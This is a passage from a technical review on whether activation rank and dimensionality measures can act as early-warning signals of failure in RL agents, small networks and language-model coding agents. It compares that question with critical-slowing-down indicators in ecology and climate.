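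Agents with a higher threshold rank performed better in a narrow set of Atari experiments that used one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. When the researchers added other models and many more settings, the link disappeared and almost reversed. These larger experiments covered 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, and 128 variations in factors such as the activation function, the amount of data and extra training losses.

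Some of these changes raised the rank without improving performance, which explains how the correlation could vanish. If a poor learning rate damages both the features and the policy, rank and performance will rise and fall together in any experiment that varies only the learning rate. Also varying the activation function adds differences in rank that are unrelated to performance. But the correlation remained strong in one common set-up, a deep Q-network with ReLU units trained for many updates on fixed data.

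Gulcehre and colleagues also describe three phases in the training of these agents. In the first, the agent learns simple behaviour, which needs few features, so its rank falls very low. In the second, it learns more complex behaviour and earns high rewards. Some agents then enter a third phase, in which they lose capacity and perform badly. Every model in the study went through the first two phases, so an alarm set off by the initial fall in rank would have been false for every agent that never entered the third. An operator using rank as a warning would have to know which phase the agent was in.

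The environment also matters. Klein and colleagues explain that some Atari games hardly change as the agent improves, while others present new situations. Algorithms that reuse old experience tend to be more sensitive to such changes than those that learn only from recent play. Treatments that preserve plasticity in one collection of robot tasks do not always do so in another. There is therefore little reason to expect a threshold fitted to a few games to hold for others. One exception may be the collapse to a very small rank that Gulcehre and colleagues found in poor agents at the end of training.

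### Collapse that depends on the architecture

*Representations Have Trajectories* tested whether a task's complexity predicts how many directions a healthy network needs, using 2,268 small networks. Each network learned from 32 examples to imitate a matrix that turned 64 random numbers into 64 outputs. The matrix's rank, which sets the number of independent directions in the correct outputs, ranged from 1 to 64.

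The rank of the task had no visible effect on the lowest stable rank that the networks reached. That minimum averaged between 2.72 and 2.83 for every task rank, and its correlation with task rank was 0.008. Architecture mattered far more. In a larger pool of 4,084 networks, the activations collapsed to a single direction and stayed there in 60% of deep linear networks, 44% of plain networks with activation functions, and 9% of networks with skip connections.

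The task mattered so little because the networks collapsed at the very start of training. All the collapsed networks in the main experiment had a stable rank of 1.05 or less after the first weight update. Half the networks started from weights of rank 1, and 54% of these collapsed, compared with 29% of those with ordinary starting weights. The collapse was therefore mostly a fault in how signals passed through an untrained network. Checking for it could help a developer reject a bad design at once, but it provides little evidence about contraction that develops later.

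The collapse rate carried over to new seeds, staying between 41% and 42.5% when the researchers repeated all 2,268 configurations with two more seeds. Early changes in rank were also associated with success. A quarter of the way through training, 618 networks had fallen to a low rank and begun to recover, and 35.8% of them eventually succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the 930 networks still at a low rank.

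A developer already knows a network's settings, however, and those alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.946, compared with 0.774 for the final rank alone. Adding the whole history of the rank to the settings raised the AUC slightly, to 0.966, but that history includes measurements from the end of training.

These numbers make the transfer of the collapse definition look more certain than it is. The definition required a stable rank of at most 1.05 and a final effective rank (on singular values) of at most 1.5. Among 192 image classifiers without skip connections, all 41 that met the definition performed at chance. But the researchers had chosen the effective-rank limit using those same classifiers, and they describe the result as a consistency check. Another 18 of the 192 failed with a high stable rank because their gradients had vanished and they had never really trained, so an alarm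 for low rank would have missed them.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Much of the apparent success in predicting when language-model agents will fail comes from recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solves one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's usual failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Within either task its AUC is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

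The usual calculation mixes the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUC = w × AUC within tasks + (1 − w) × AUC across tasks

Here w is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which both runs come from the same model attempting the same task. It is tiny in large collections. In one set of 5,000 attempts, w was 0.00068, so a monitor that went from chance to perfect at separating successful from failed attempts within tasks would raise the pooled AUC by only 0.0003.

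The researchers separated the two kinds of AUC for about 80,000 attempts at coding tasks by three Llama models using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and run code.

| What the predictor sees | Pooled AUC | AUC within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
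| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The signal from the run itself was close to chance in the first few turns and grew stronger over time. In a second collection, of 67,074 attempts by the stronger model Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUC stayed at about 0.5 even after 20 turns.

Access to activations did little to help predict failure. The researchers fitted linear probes to the hidden states of two open models that had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the average AUC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The probes were not simply broken, because they identified other things very well, such as which software project the agent was working on. For the second model, the data rule out an AUC of about 0.554 or more.

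This makes it unclear how to interpret the early success of the probes that Ruan and colleagues trained. They tested the probes on new tasks, but a probe that had learned to recognize hard tasks would also do well on those. Such a probe is still useful for saving computation, since a hopeless task is worth abandoning whatever the reason, but an operator can't use it to detect that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

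Stopping attempts early requires a much better monitor than any tested. In simulations with a fixed token budget, early stopping helped only when the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to attempt based on their known difficulty was far more effective. With one model and a budget of 2 million tokens, it raised the number of solved tasks from 53 to 162.

Transfer to better models looks difficult too. Across 17 models, the within-task AUC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than ability, but the pattern suggests that an alarm developed on a weak agent could stop predicting failure when developers switch to a stronger one.

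None of these monitors measured effective dimensionality, but a windowed participation ratio would face the same difficulty because some tasks involve more varied text than others. If the tasks with less varied text also happened to be the harder ones, low dimensionality would predict which tasks an agent fails, but not which attempts at a given task fail. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task would show whether it predicts failure within a task too.

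### Do agents fail suddenly?

An early warning also needs something to change before the failure. *Automata from Agent Traces* classified 1,292 of SWE-agent's 1,329 failures (97%) as sudden and found no pattern of gradual decline. If the activations behaved the same way, there would rarely be a slow contraction to detect.

The evidence that failure is sudden is weaker than it appears from the percentage. The researchers mapped which actions normally follow which, then checked whether each run's fit to the map fell gradually. Nearly all runs, successful or failed, fitted the map almost perfectly, which left little room for a gradual fall. However, in the same study, the mix of actions in failed runs first diverged from that in successful runs 8.7% of the way through, and features from the first half of a run predicted failure almost as well as features from the whole run. Some of that early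 difference may again reflect task difficulty. The study did not examine activations, which could change gradually while the actions still looked normal.

In the study, higher loop counts pointed to failure in coding but to success on the web, so a rule about actions can reverse between tasks. Predictors transferred better between language models. In simulated customer service, a predictor fitted to one model's runs had an average AUC of 0.786 on another model's runs, compared with 0.877 on runs from the same model.

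### Slowing-down indicators in the field

Unlike most measures of contraction, critical slowing down has a mathematical theory that should apply to lakes, climate models and neural networks alike. If a common theory were enough to make a signal transfer, indicators of critical slowing down should have a good record outside the systems that inspired them.

Early warning signals have performed poorly on lake data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world. Few of the abrupt changes were the kind of critical transition the theory describes, and most indicators did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several variables did slightly better than those based on one. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data, and the same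 freedom of choice can lead an activation monitor to overfit.

In *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces*, Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues (2023) also found the traditional indicators unreliable in simulations of chaotic systems, including a model in which rising carbon dioxide suddenly breaks up low clouds. The theory behind the indicators assumes small random disturbances around a resting state, but chaotic systems fluctuate strongly on their own.

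Their alternative is to train a neural network only on the system's behaviour before the tipping point and use it to predict the future step by step. The alarm goes off at the first predicted moment that violates a known physical law by more than a set amount. For the clouds, the forecast came nearly two and a half years ahead and was off by ten days. For air flowing over a wing, the method also worked at a Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow tends to be, five times as high as in training. The law used there, that air cannot pile up or vanish at any point, holds in both conditions.

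The theory of slowing down has mainly helped explain why the indicators sometimes fail. It specifies when they should work, so an ecologist who finds no warning can ask whether the change was too fast, the noise too strong or the transition of another kind. But it has not produced a threshold that holds across systems, and its conditions are hard to check in advance. Explanations of contraction are even narrower, since those based on bootstrapped targets, clipped policy updates and weak skip connections each apply only to particular networks. The wing example suggests that an alarm transfers when it checks something that must stay true in every healthy run, but nobody has found such a rule for the number of directions in a network's activations.
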